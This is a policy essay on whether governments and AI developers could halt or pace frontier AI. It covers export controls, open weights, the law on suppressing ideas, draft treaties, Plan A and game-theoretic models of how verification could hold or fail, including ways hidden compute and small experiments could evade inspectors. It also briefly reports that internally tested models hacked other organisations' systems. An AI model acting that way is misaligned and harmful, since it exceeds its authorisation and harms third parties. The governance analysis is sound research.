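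A government can give suppliers a reason to withhold computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule requires the owner of a data centre outside China to have a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies. BIS (2026) explains that it wants to prevent companies from using remote computing to get round existing limits on chip shipments.

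The rule extends American control to data centres in other countries, but it doesn't take away the chips that Chinese companies already have at home. It also doesn't limit what American developers do with their own chips.

If all chip sales stopped, developers could still use the chips they already have. If training methods kept improving at the historical rate, in two years those chips could do the equivalent of eight times as much training as they can now. The gain might be smaller, because developers need computing power to find better methods, but improvement would continue.

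### Whoever released open weights

Developers of open models can stop releasing new ones or attach stricter licences to them, but they can't recall those already released. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

Governments can try to restrict what people do with the copies. Tech Policy Press reports that some American officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, and that the industry campaigned against the idea. The article agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that open models should have to meet safety requirements.

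The government might also lose in court. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government little room to regulate open weights. Even a lawful ban would mostly affect American businesses, which have lawyers and auditors, and would do little to stop a researcher abroad from using weights they already have.

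| Who | What they can stop | How | What would continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | Its own training and releases | Its own decision | All other developers' work |
| Leading developers together | Most work at the frontier, for some months | Agreement, at some legal risk | Followers' work and open models |
| US government | Use of a closed American model; sales of advanced chips | Export controls and informal pressure | Training in the US, unless Congress acts; work abroad |
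| Chinese government | Public AI services in China, and probably research there | Registration rules and influence over companies | Work in other countries |
| European Union | Sales of a model in Europe | AI Act | Training, and sales elsewhere |
| Chip makers and cloud providers | New chips and rented computing power | Refusal to supply | Work on chips already sold |
| Developers of open models | Their own future releases | Their own decision | Use of every copy already downloaded |

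### Can the law restrain an idea?

None of the powers in the table can make people forget a method. Trade secret law doesn't help either, because it protects a company's secrets for the company's own benefit and allows independent discovery. A law that supported a halt would have to restrict a method no matter who found it.

American export rules don't apply to unclassified information that is "published", meaning that the public can get it and is free to pass it on. They also exclude fundamental research, whose results scientists normally share. A company might therefore need a licence to explain a controlled method privately to a foreign engineer, but it could post the same method on its website without one.

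The government has treated weights similarly. In January 2025 it introduced controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the law firm King & Spalding notes that open-weight models were exempt. The Commerce Department reasoned that their benefits outweighed their risks at that time. The Trump administration abandoned the whole rule four months later.

The Harvard Law Review suggests that the exception for widely available software might even have protected Fable. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic's customers could use the model but couldn't copy it or give it to anyone else.

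### Encryption and the Bernstein case

The US government once tried much harder to control an algorithm. In the early 1990s, it classed strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented, both as a paper and as source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued.

The next year, a federal judge held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech before it happens. The court then withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without settling the question. Another federal appeals court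 did rule in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

Model weights are harder to classify as speech than source code, because people read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. The law gives the strongest protection to research papers, which are certainly speech and are also the easiest way for a method to spread.

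### Secret patents and secrets from birth

Two older laws do allow the government to suppress technical knowledge. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency believes publishing it would harm national security. An order lasts a year, and the government can renew it. The inventor can ask for compensation, but faces up to two years in prison for revealing the invention. Thousands of these orders are in force.

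In 1978, the US government imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. It withdrew the order within months, after academics protested.

The act would cover few improvements in AI. It works through patent applications, and a company that wants to keep a training method secret doesn't need to apply for a patent. Another developer that found the same method independently could use it freely.

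The Atomic Energy Act goes further and restricts all information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person works alone and has never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Unlike the patent law, a rule like this would in theory cover a discovery that an AI agent made on somebody's home computer.

The government tested this doctrine in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no access to classified papers and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge, Robert Warren, banned the article in March. He knew the ban was unusual, but feared that mistakenly allowing publication could help cause a nuclear war.

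In September, during the magazine's appeal, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the doctrine was constitutional.

The ban applied to one magazine and one of the most dangerous ideas, and it held for about six months. It failed because someone else could work the idea out. This would happen more often in AI, where many companies are looking for the same improvements. But a six-month delay matters more in a field where methods go out of date quickly, especially if the purpose is a short pause.

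### Should governments try?

The most ambitious proposals for a halt include some protection for algorithmic secrets. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development when they decide to. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. Their plan relies heavily on controlling chips, but it also covers security for model weights and algorithmic secrets. They list how developers could protect those secrets, and how governments could help, as open research questions.

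The argument for including secrets is that better methods weaken every other control. Suppose governments cap training runs at 10 units of computing power because a dangerous model would take 50. If someone leaks a method that makes training ten times as efficient, the dangerous model takes only 5 units, and every group allowed to use 10 can build it. A government that controls chips but ignores methods would have to keep lowering its cap, often without knowing that it needed to.

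Caputo argues that governments shouldn't make restrictions on information a main strategy. Regulators would struggle to know which ideas to restrict. If researchers had to register every promising idea, they would lose a lot of time for an uncertain benefit, and a government with the power to suppress ideas could easily abuse it. He also doubts that secrecy would last, and points out that DeepSeek reproduced the abilities of OpenAI's o1 within months from very little information. He would allow restrictions only in extremely narrow and dangerous areas.

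The o1 case supports him even if DeepSeek, which already had GRPO, didn't need OpenAI's example. Even if an American secrecy law had kept OpenAI's engineers quiet, it couldn't have stopped a Chinese company that was working on the same problem.

Automated research makes it even harder to choose what to restrict. Under a born-secret rule for AI, someone would have to decide which of the changes tried in Prime Intellect's roughly 10,000 training runs were dangerous. Thousands of people have also copied the code for running similar searches at home.

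As an alternative, Caputo mentions patent buyouts, in which a government pays an inventor for control of an invention. A buyout could reward a company for giving up a dangerous method. But a patent normally makes the description of an invention public, so the government would have to combine the buyout with a secrecy order. A US patent also has no force in China.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because Barnett and Scher ask how companies can guard methods that are still secret, while Caputo mainly objects to government control over ideas in general. Guarding existing secrets is also much easier to defend in court, because the government has more power over people who have agreed to keep them. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without the review his contract required. A government that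 funded AI research, or brought it into a classified programme, could require the researchers to sign similar contracts.

Such contracts could protect a new and valuable method for a while, but they would slow research inside the programme. They would not restrict methods that developers around the world already use, such as the transformer and GRPO.

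## What would a coordinated halt have to contain?

In June 2026, Anthropic said a credible halt would require several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the halt, what ends it and who settles disputes. The company expects that it would slow down or pause too if those terms were met.

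These conditions are demanding because improvements spread easily. If only one developer stops, followers keep learning from the others. In the earlier example based on Gan's model, this learning halved the followers' catch-up time.

Stopping in one country isn't enough either. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the US and China both stopped but nobody else did, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both figures are rough judgements.

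The developers need to stop under the same conditions because a company can give up large training runs and still improve its methods. If two companies stopped training but only one also stopped its research, the other would have much better methods when training resumed, even if it couldn't test its ideas at full scale during the halt.

A coordinated halt would need a way to check compliance, because anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. It cites the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the US and the Soviet Union as evidence that rivals can check on each other, but adds that such arrangements took decades to build.

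Competitors also have reasons to doubt a developer's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation approaching $1 trillion days before it called for a pause. A halt would freeze the ranking of developers with Anthropic near the top, so a Chinese developer that was behind would want more than Anthropic's assurances, even though the timing doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere.

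Two groups have proposed detailed agreements between governments. One would ban much of the research that produces algorithmic improvements, and the other would publish nearly all of it.

### A treaty that bans research

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a full draft treaty. They want to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until developers can build it safely, which could take decades.

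The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval, and smaller ones don't. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of existing models, because nobody can withdraw the ones that have been openly released. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be at a declared site that inspectors can monitor.

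These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek used about four times the maximum to train R1, and OpenAI probably used about 66 times the maximum to train GPT-5.

The draft also restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly increase its capability or dramatically reduce the computing power it needs
- ways to spread training across unmonitored sites or evade the limits
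- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

The line in the first category would be hard to draw. The transformer would clearly cross it. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time is not dramatic, but a hundred such savings would together cut the time by 63% (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A regulator who judged each finding separately could let all of them through.

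A technical body would decide which research to ban and which only to monitor. An executive council, at first just the US and China, would oversee it, and either country could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit or widen the research ban at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either government could therefore block a lasting response to a newly discovered method that made the limits too generous.

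### How inspectors would find forbidden research

Chip monitoring can reveal a large training run but can easily miss a search for better methods. Prime Intellect's agents used about 14,000 processor-hours to look for improvements to a small model. If those processors were about as fast as H100s, 16 H100s could do the same work in about 36 days outside any monitored site.

The draft therefore relies heavily on watching people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations that might be doing forbidden research. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building frontier models.

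Automated research weakens this part of the plan. If a dozen people can direct thousands of agents, there are fewer people to interview and fewer who might report a violation. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, they thought existing models couldn't yet do much to advance AI research. By August 2026, agents were doing much of OpenAI's research work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments need to control how people use finished models as well as how they train new ones, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

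A list of approved methods would be another check. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to show the code and data to inspectors, and both an American and a Chinese inspector would have to approve the run in writing. If the inspectors found a method that wasn't on the list, they could refuse permission and would have evidence of illegal research. A company could still discover a method in secret, but it would have trouble using it in a declared run of any size.

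These checks would create a new way for algorithmic ideas to spread between developers. The draft forbids inspectors from removing storage devices, but an inspector could remember an idea as short as the attention mechanism. Scher and colleagues accept leaks of sensitive information and the loss of America's lead as drawbacks of the agreement.

Governments could also request up to 20 inspections of suspicious sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the US and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Both would still have their intelligence services, and a refusal would look suspicious.

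### What better methods do to a fixed limit

Scher and colleagues don't like restricting research, but they argue that limits on computing power would soon fail without it. They assume that the computing power needed for a given result falls threefold each year, which is close to the 2.8-fold estimate of Ho and colleagues. A model that takes C operations to train today would then come within the limit after

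t = ln(C / 10^24) / ln 3 years

For R1, at about 4 × 10^24 operations, t is about 15 months. For GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, it is just under four years.

The same arithmetic applies to small clusters. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. After two years of algorithmic progress, they could get the same result in about 12 weeks, and nobody would be monitoring them.

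Sudden advances would be harder to manage than steady ones. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at once. But a limit on the size of training runs also limits the benefit of methods that help most at large scale. If the most valuable improvements are methods like these, the limit would erode more slowly than the average rate of progress suggests.

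Distillation is a gap in the limits even without new methods. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on the 4 billion tokens of R1's answers takes roughly

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 8 × 10^20 operations

That is less than a tenth of the level at which monitoring starts. A developer could therefore transfer any open model's abilities to a smaller one without asking permission. Many more people could then run a model close to the frontier, though the frontier itself wouldn't advance.

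### Plan A: keep going, but in public

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a very different proposal, *AI 2040*, which describes how the US and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains its main steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The US and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The group behind the plan thinks the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. They would move these chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors could see what the other was doing. The monitoring technology would take another one or two years to develop.

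Companies could then keep training models at these sites, but only up to a shared capability ceiling that the two governments would raise together. The governments would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, once AI matched the most brilliant humans. During the pause, which would last until about 2040, they would use those systems to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development.

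The plan's most unusual feature is how it treats algorithmic knowledge. Companies would have to publish almost all their methods, code and experiments, though the weights and some of the training data would stay secret. If either government objected to a method, the two could agree to ban it. The governments would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as methods that work only with a great deal of computing power, and try to make progress come mainly from using more chips.

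| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | None above 10^24 operations; approval needed from 10^22 | Allowed at monitored sites, up to a rising ceiling on capability; pause from about 2035 |
| Research on methods | Banned or monitored if it would significantly advance general AI | Mostly allowed, but public; governments can ban particular methods |
| Who decides | The US and China, each with a veto, and a technical body | The US and China together, with other countries mostly as observers |
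| How breaches come to light | Monitored chips, interviews, auditors, whistleblowers, inspections | Monitored chips, auditors, and outsiders who study the published research |
| When it ends | When superintelligence looks safe, possibly after decades | When AI is demonstrably safe to trust, perhaps in 2040 |

Semafor compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. The resemblance is partly deliberate. Alexander explains that the American government makes only good decisions in the scenario, while other countries, including China, follow their own interests and cheat when it suits them. The scenario is therefore a test of whether a wise American government could succeed, and it gives little evidence about whether a real one would try.

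### Secrecy or transparency?

An earlier proposal took the opposite approach to algorithmic knowledge. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that America's leading AI companies were letting China have their most important secrets. He thought those secrets could soon be worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. He wanted isolated data centres, strict staff vetting and government help, and believed only dozens of people needed to know the details of any one breakthrough.

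Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, which assumes that rivals couldn't soon find the same methods independently. Leaks, which he had warned about, probably explain part of why followers are only months behind. But DeepSeek soon answered o1 with a model built using its own method, which suggests that secrecy would have delayed rivals less than he hoped.

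Secrecy also makes a joint halt harder to check. If American researchers work in sealed buildings, China can't tell whether they have stopped, so it has good reason to continue its own research. A national lead might give the leading country time for safety work, but it wouldn't give rivals a reason to slow down.

The AI Futures Project starts from the opposite assumption, that methods will leak whatever governments do. It guessed what share of algorithmic progress would reach secret projects under three arrangements. With full publication, the share was about 67%. If researchers worked inside a secure site but could go home, and only edited reports came out, it was 47%. If researchers couldn't leave or send any information out, it was still 14%. The group admits these guesses are very rough. It prefers full publication despite the higher share, mainly because it fears bad regulation more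 than secret projects.

Ajeya Cotra of METR supports this choice because of her experience assessing AI companies from outside. METR had to send companies specific questions and justify each piece of information it wanted to publish. For months, only a few of its staff could discuss the answers. If all research were public, outsiders could look for dangers that nobody had thought to ask about, and competing companies could report each other's violations. She recognises that this would destroy very valuable trade secrets and much of America's lead, and expects governments to settle for independent audits.

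Transparency could also weaken the incentive to race, because a company gains much less from a new method if its competitors can read about it the same day. But in the programming contests that Yin and Wang studied, participants set more records when they could see the leading solutions. Full publication might speed up the search for better methods even while making it less profitable. The plan also relies on effective bans on particular methods, and a ban can't withdraw a method that everyone has already read.

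Some critics would instead forbid researchers from sharing new methods with anyone outside a vetted group, and have the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories. This could slow the field considerably. But both governments would then know about any very efficient method, and each could suspect the other of using it on a few hidden chips, even if the method were kept from the public.

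People who favour open release of models worry instead that a few companies or governments could gain too much power. The Centre for Future Generations argues that open-weight models help prevent this, but only if society has strong defences against misuse. This argument assumes that defenders can use a new capability at least as quickly as attackers. GLM-5.3's test attacks on Firefox give some reason to doubt that assumption.

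Plan A offers these people a compromise. Anyone could buy time on the monitored computers and experiment with the latest models, but nobody could download the weights. To protect the weights, the plan limits data leaving a research site to about one megabyte a second. Alexander thinks stealing the weights over the network would take decades, but at the full rate, a file the size of Qwen3.5 (807 gigabytes) would take just over nine days. The limit therefore depends on the plan's other safeguards, such as a public copy of everything that leaves the site, which would make it harder for a thief to use much of the connection unnoticed.

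### Can developers share safety research alone?

Governments might avoid much of this dispute if developers could publish their safety research and keep everything else secret. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that both countries publish their latest work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and on controlling systems that might not. It argues that hiding a good safety technique makes it more likely that someone else will build an uncontrollable model. Even if only American companies published, Chinese developers could build the techniques into their open models.

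OpenAI raised a similar concern in December 2025, saying that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

But safety techniques can also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback helps models behave as people want, and it made language models far more useful as products. Anthropic's agents were looking for a reliable way for weak models to supervise stronger ones. Such a method would help any developer train stronger models.

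Developers can more safely share accident reports, tests for dangerous abilities and ways of monitoring agents. Even these can help a competitor a little, since a report that a model can do something new shows that it is possible. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest that companies don't regard all such information as harmless.

Developers might share more safety research after agreeing to a halt than before, because they would lose less by publishing. During a race, a competitor can use a published technique in its next model. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would stop the competitor from using an unapproved technique in any large run.

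### Where the talks stand

Both plans depend on the US and China, which have so far discussed much smaller steps. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing internally had hacked other organisations' systems. The companies paused training new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but neither began a formal pause.

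The two governments had planned a dialogue on AI for September, following a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side. Before the meeting, the Center for American Progress proposed five results:

1. An emergency line for urgent concerns about AI safety.
2. A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing development.
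3. A regular working group on how each country uses tests and restrictions to control the pace.
4. A joint declaration that both sides should publish research on alignment and control.
5. A statement by the two presidents about the risk of losing control of AI.

None of these would stop a training run, but the definition could become the trigger that Anthropic says a halt needs. The working group could start discussing how to check compliance, which the proposals otherwise leave open.

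The definition is also where the two sides seemed closest. In a post that many observers took as a statement of Beijing's terms, China's state broadcaster asked the US to distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and to show first that any rules applied to American companies. In a speech that summer, Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. The US wanted to discuss cooperation against AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that companies in both countries police themselves.

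Bessent rejected a halt on 8 September, the day American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause." That is an argument against stopping alone and doesn't rule out an agreement under which both countries stop, though it gives little sign that he wanted one.

According to one report before the meeting, the AI discussion would not happen. It is unclear what the September talks achieved, or whether the two countries made progress on AI at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen in November. The US tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' access to overseas computing power that month.

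Those restrictions could also give the US something to offer. Under the draft treaty, only countries that join can buy AI chips, so China would have a reason to accept inspections. But the US would have to treat chips as a reward for joining the halt, whereas the Trump administration's declared aim is American dominance in AI.

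## Could an agreement hold while knowledge and computing power keep growing?

The US and China would each be better off under an agreed pause than in a race, but each would gain most by continuing in secret while the other stopped. Gan analyzes this temptation as a game, using his model of a follower that researches and copies.

In his example, survival is worth 1 to each country. Control over the most powerful AI is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless only one advances and gets all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A shared pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, while advancing secretly is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 if the rival never responds.

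| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether its rival pauses (3.2 versus 2.5) or advances (1.0 versus 0.6). So both advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

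### What monitoring has to achieve

Monitoring helps because a country that catches its rival cheating can restart its own programme, which cuts the cheat's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. If p is the chance of catching the cheat in time, the average payoff from cheating is p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2. Once p reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, that is no better than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement.

The chance depends on how often inspectors would find evidence and how long they have to find it. If they would make m findings a month on average, the chance of at least one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This reaches 32% when mw is 0.383, so deterrence requires

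m ≥ 0.383 / w

Here w is the response time, which is the follower's catch-up time minus any delay before the leader can restart.

Both countries must also be willing to pay for the inspections. The pause is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, and Gan sets the price of monitoring at 27 times m. Neither country would therefore accept more than 1.5/27 ≈ 0.056 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if

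w ≥ 0.383 / (1.5/27) ≈ 6.9 months

Deterrence in this sense is quite weak. With a response time of 12 months, deterrence requires only 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months, and at that rate a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time. Catching 90% of secret programmes within the 12 months would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would accept. A government that thinks one successful breakout would be fatal might not sign on these terms, even if its rival had no incentive to cheat.

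Monitoring doesn't guarantee cooperation either. If each government expects the other to cheat, both still do best by racing.

### Why time runs out

In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months even while both countries obey the pause. A country that starts cheating after two years therefore has 16 times as much computing power as at the start. Under his square-root rule, its own research runs four times as fast, but the leader's frozen models are no further ahead than before.

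| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed per month | Gain over racing, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | −0.30 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the burden of inspections would outweigh the value of the pause to either country.

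Other assumptions give very different dates:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
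| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's progress instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. Gan's model suggests it would cut the risk of catastrophe during cooperation by about a third. The pause is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for inspections.

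For the US and China, the follower's own research may matter more. China's share of the world's chips suggested a catch-up time of about eight months rather than twelve. With that catch-up time, interpolating between Gan's cases gives a pause that would hold for only about four months.

None of these dates is a forecast. Gan chose the values of survival and control without evidence, because none exists, and he also assumed the monitoring cost and a fixed 12-month response time for the leader. The example also requires that the follower could use a temporary lead, perhaps for an attack, because otherwise cheating would not benefit it. A follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the frozen leader, but the leader would restart on schedule at month 36 and still be the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists.

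The threat to restart also has to be believable. When Gan replaced the risks he had chosen with those from his simulation, a race carried an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught its rival cheating early in the pause would then rather keep pausing than race. The threat would work only after about six months of safety research had made a race safe enough, and by month 10.4 the inspections would cost too much. Governments that believe a race would be disastrous have more reason to sign, but less reason to carry out the threat that makes the agreement hold.

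In all of Gan's variations that start with some response time, that time shrinks because computing power keeps growing. An agreement that also stopped each country from adding chips would remove that cause, but the countries could still improve their methods.

### What can inspectors see?

Gan uses a single rate of findings for every kind of cheating, but some kinds are much harder to hide than others. A frontier training run needs a large data centre, whose power supply and cooling are difficult to disguise. A search like Prime Intellect's for better methods would fit on 16 processors, and a researcher can think of an idea without any equipment.

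Suppose a follower starts cheating after a year, when it needs 8.6 months to catch up. It spends the first six months on small experiments that inspectors can't detect and only the last 2.6 months on large runs. To deter it, inspectors would need to make 0.383/2.6 ≈ 0.15 findings a month, more than two and a half times the rate the countries would pay for in Gan's example. Watching only large data centres might cost much less than he assumes, which would make that rate more affordable.

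Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China. The routes include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. A country that had acquired chips secretly to get round export controls might be reluctant to declare them under a treaty.

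Even at a declared site, inspectors have to tell capability research from other work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every company log each job on its chips, including who ran it and on which model. An auditor could then check what share of computing power goes to capability research. In one of their examples, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%, and the company uses 51% to serve customers.

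Dean and Larsen, who also worked on Plan A, concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Under Gan's square-root rule, a company that hid 6% of its computing power and used all of it for research would keep about 30% of its former research speed (√(6/66) ≈ 0.30). That is more than twice the speed of the follower's own research in Gan's main example.

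Much of the technology for checking an agreement doesn't exist yet. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that government and industry build test equipment and one fully verifiable data centre, and run prize competitions. It also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways of monitoring computing power without the other country's help. Such monitoring would be valuable under the draft treaty because either government could block an inspection on its own territory.

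### Do ideas stop when the experiments stop?

How much hidden research matters depends on whether algorithmic progress requires large experiments. If most of it does, limits on computing power also slow the discovery of new methods. If researchers can make most of it by thinking and running small tests, they can accumulate new methods during a pause and apply them all when it ends.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the case for worrying about stored methods. Once AI systems can do all AI research, better software could help produce still better software, fast enough to yield dramatically more capable systems within months on the same chips. Forethought recognises two obstacles: a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation can take months. But better methods also reduce the computing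 power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them.

But the evidence that some methods help most at large scale is a reason to think an agreement could hold. A hidden team with a few processors can run many more small experiments and still never learn whether its ideas work in a frontier model.

A simple calculation gives an idea of what is at stake. In a two-year pause, computing power grows 16-fold if it keeps doubling every six months, and efficiency grows 8-fold if methods keep improving at the historical rate. At the fourteenfold yearly growth estimated earlier for frontier effective compute, these gains correspond to the following amounts of progress:

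| What continues during the pause | Growth in effective compute | Equivalent progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 128-fold | About 22 months |
| Chips only | 16-fold | About 13 months |
| Methods only | 8-fold | About 9 months |
| Neither | None | None |

In the first case, the pause would delay the use of nearly two years' progress but prevent little of it. Developers couldn't get the whole gain as soon as the pause ended, because they would still have to train models and some untested methods would fail. But progress just after the pause could be much faster than before it.

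A limit on computing power would probably slow research without stopping it. The transformer's large gain at scale suggests that the slowdown would be considerable. But Gundlach and his co-authors found that the gain grows with scale by comparing small networks of several sizes. A hidden team could do the same and save the methods whose benefits seemed to grow with network size. An agreement could reduce this danger if, as it ended, it raised the limits in small steps, with tests after each one.

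### Is a pause practical, or fair?

The Internet Governance Project, a research group, has long argued that a pause can't work because every government and company in the industry would have to comply, and rival states wouldn't trust each other or want inspectors near their most advanced systems. Even if monitoring exposed a violation, nobody could force a large country to stop. An effective moratorium would require worldwide surveillance of computing.

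Gan's game partly addresses the point about enforcement, because nobody has to force the violator to stop as long as the other country can resume its own work in time. But his monitoring cost doesn't include the military and commercial secrets that a country might reveal to inspectors. A government that values those secrets highly may refuse even inexpensive monitoring. The Internet Governance Project reports that when it tried to set up a neutral body for attributing cyberattacks, people knew what was needed but couldn't get states to commit.

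Public opinion could make it somewhat easier for the US to commit to an agreement. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans, including a majority of each party's supporters, said AI is developing too fast. But people who want slower progress may still oppose letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for controlling a dangerous technology. The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that limiting their spread took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those limits were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

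Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI, but better methods keep reducing the number needed for a given capability. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium. At first, governments could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

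Another objection is that calls for a pause protect the leading companies. That is a fair worry about an agreement that froze everyone in place, but under Plan A all AI research would be public, so the AI Futures Project expects dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier. The leaders would lose much of their advantage. However, if the agreement then collapsed, many more developers would be ready to race.

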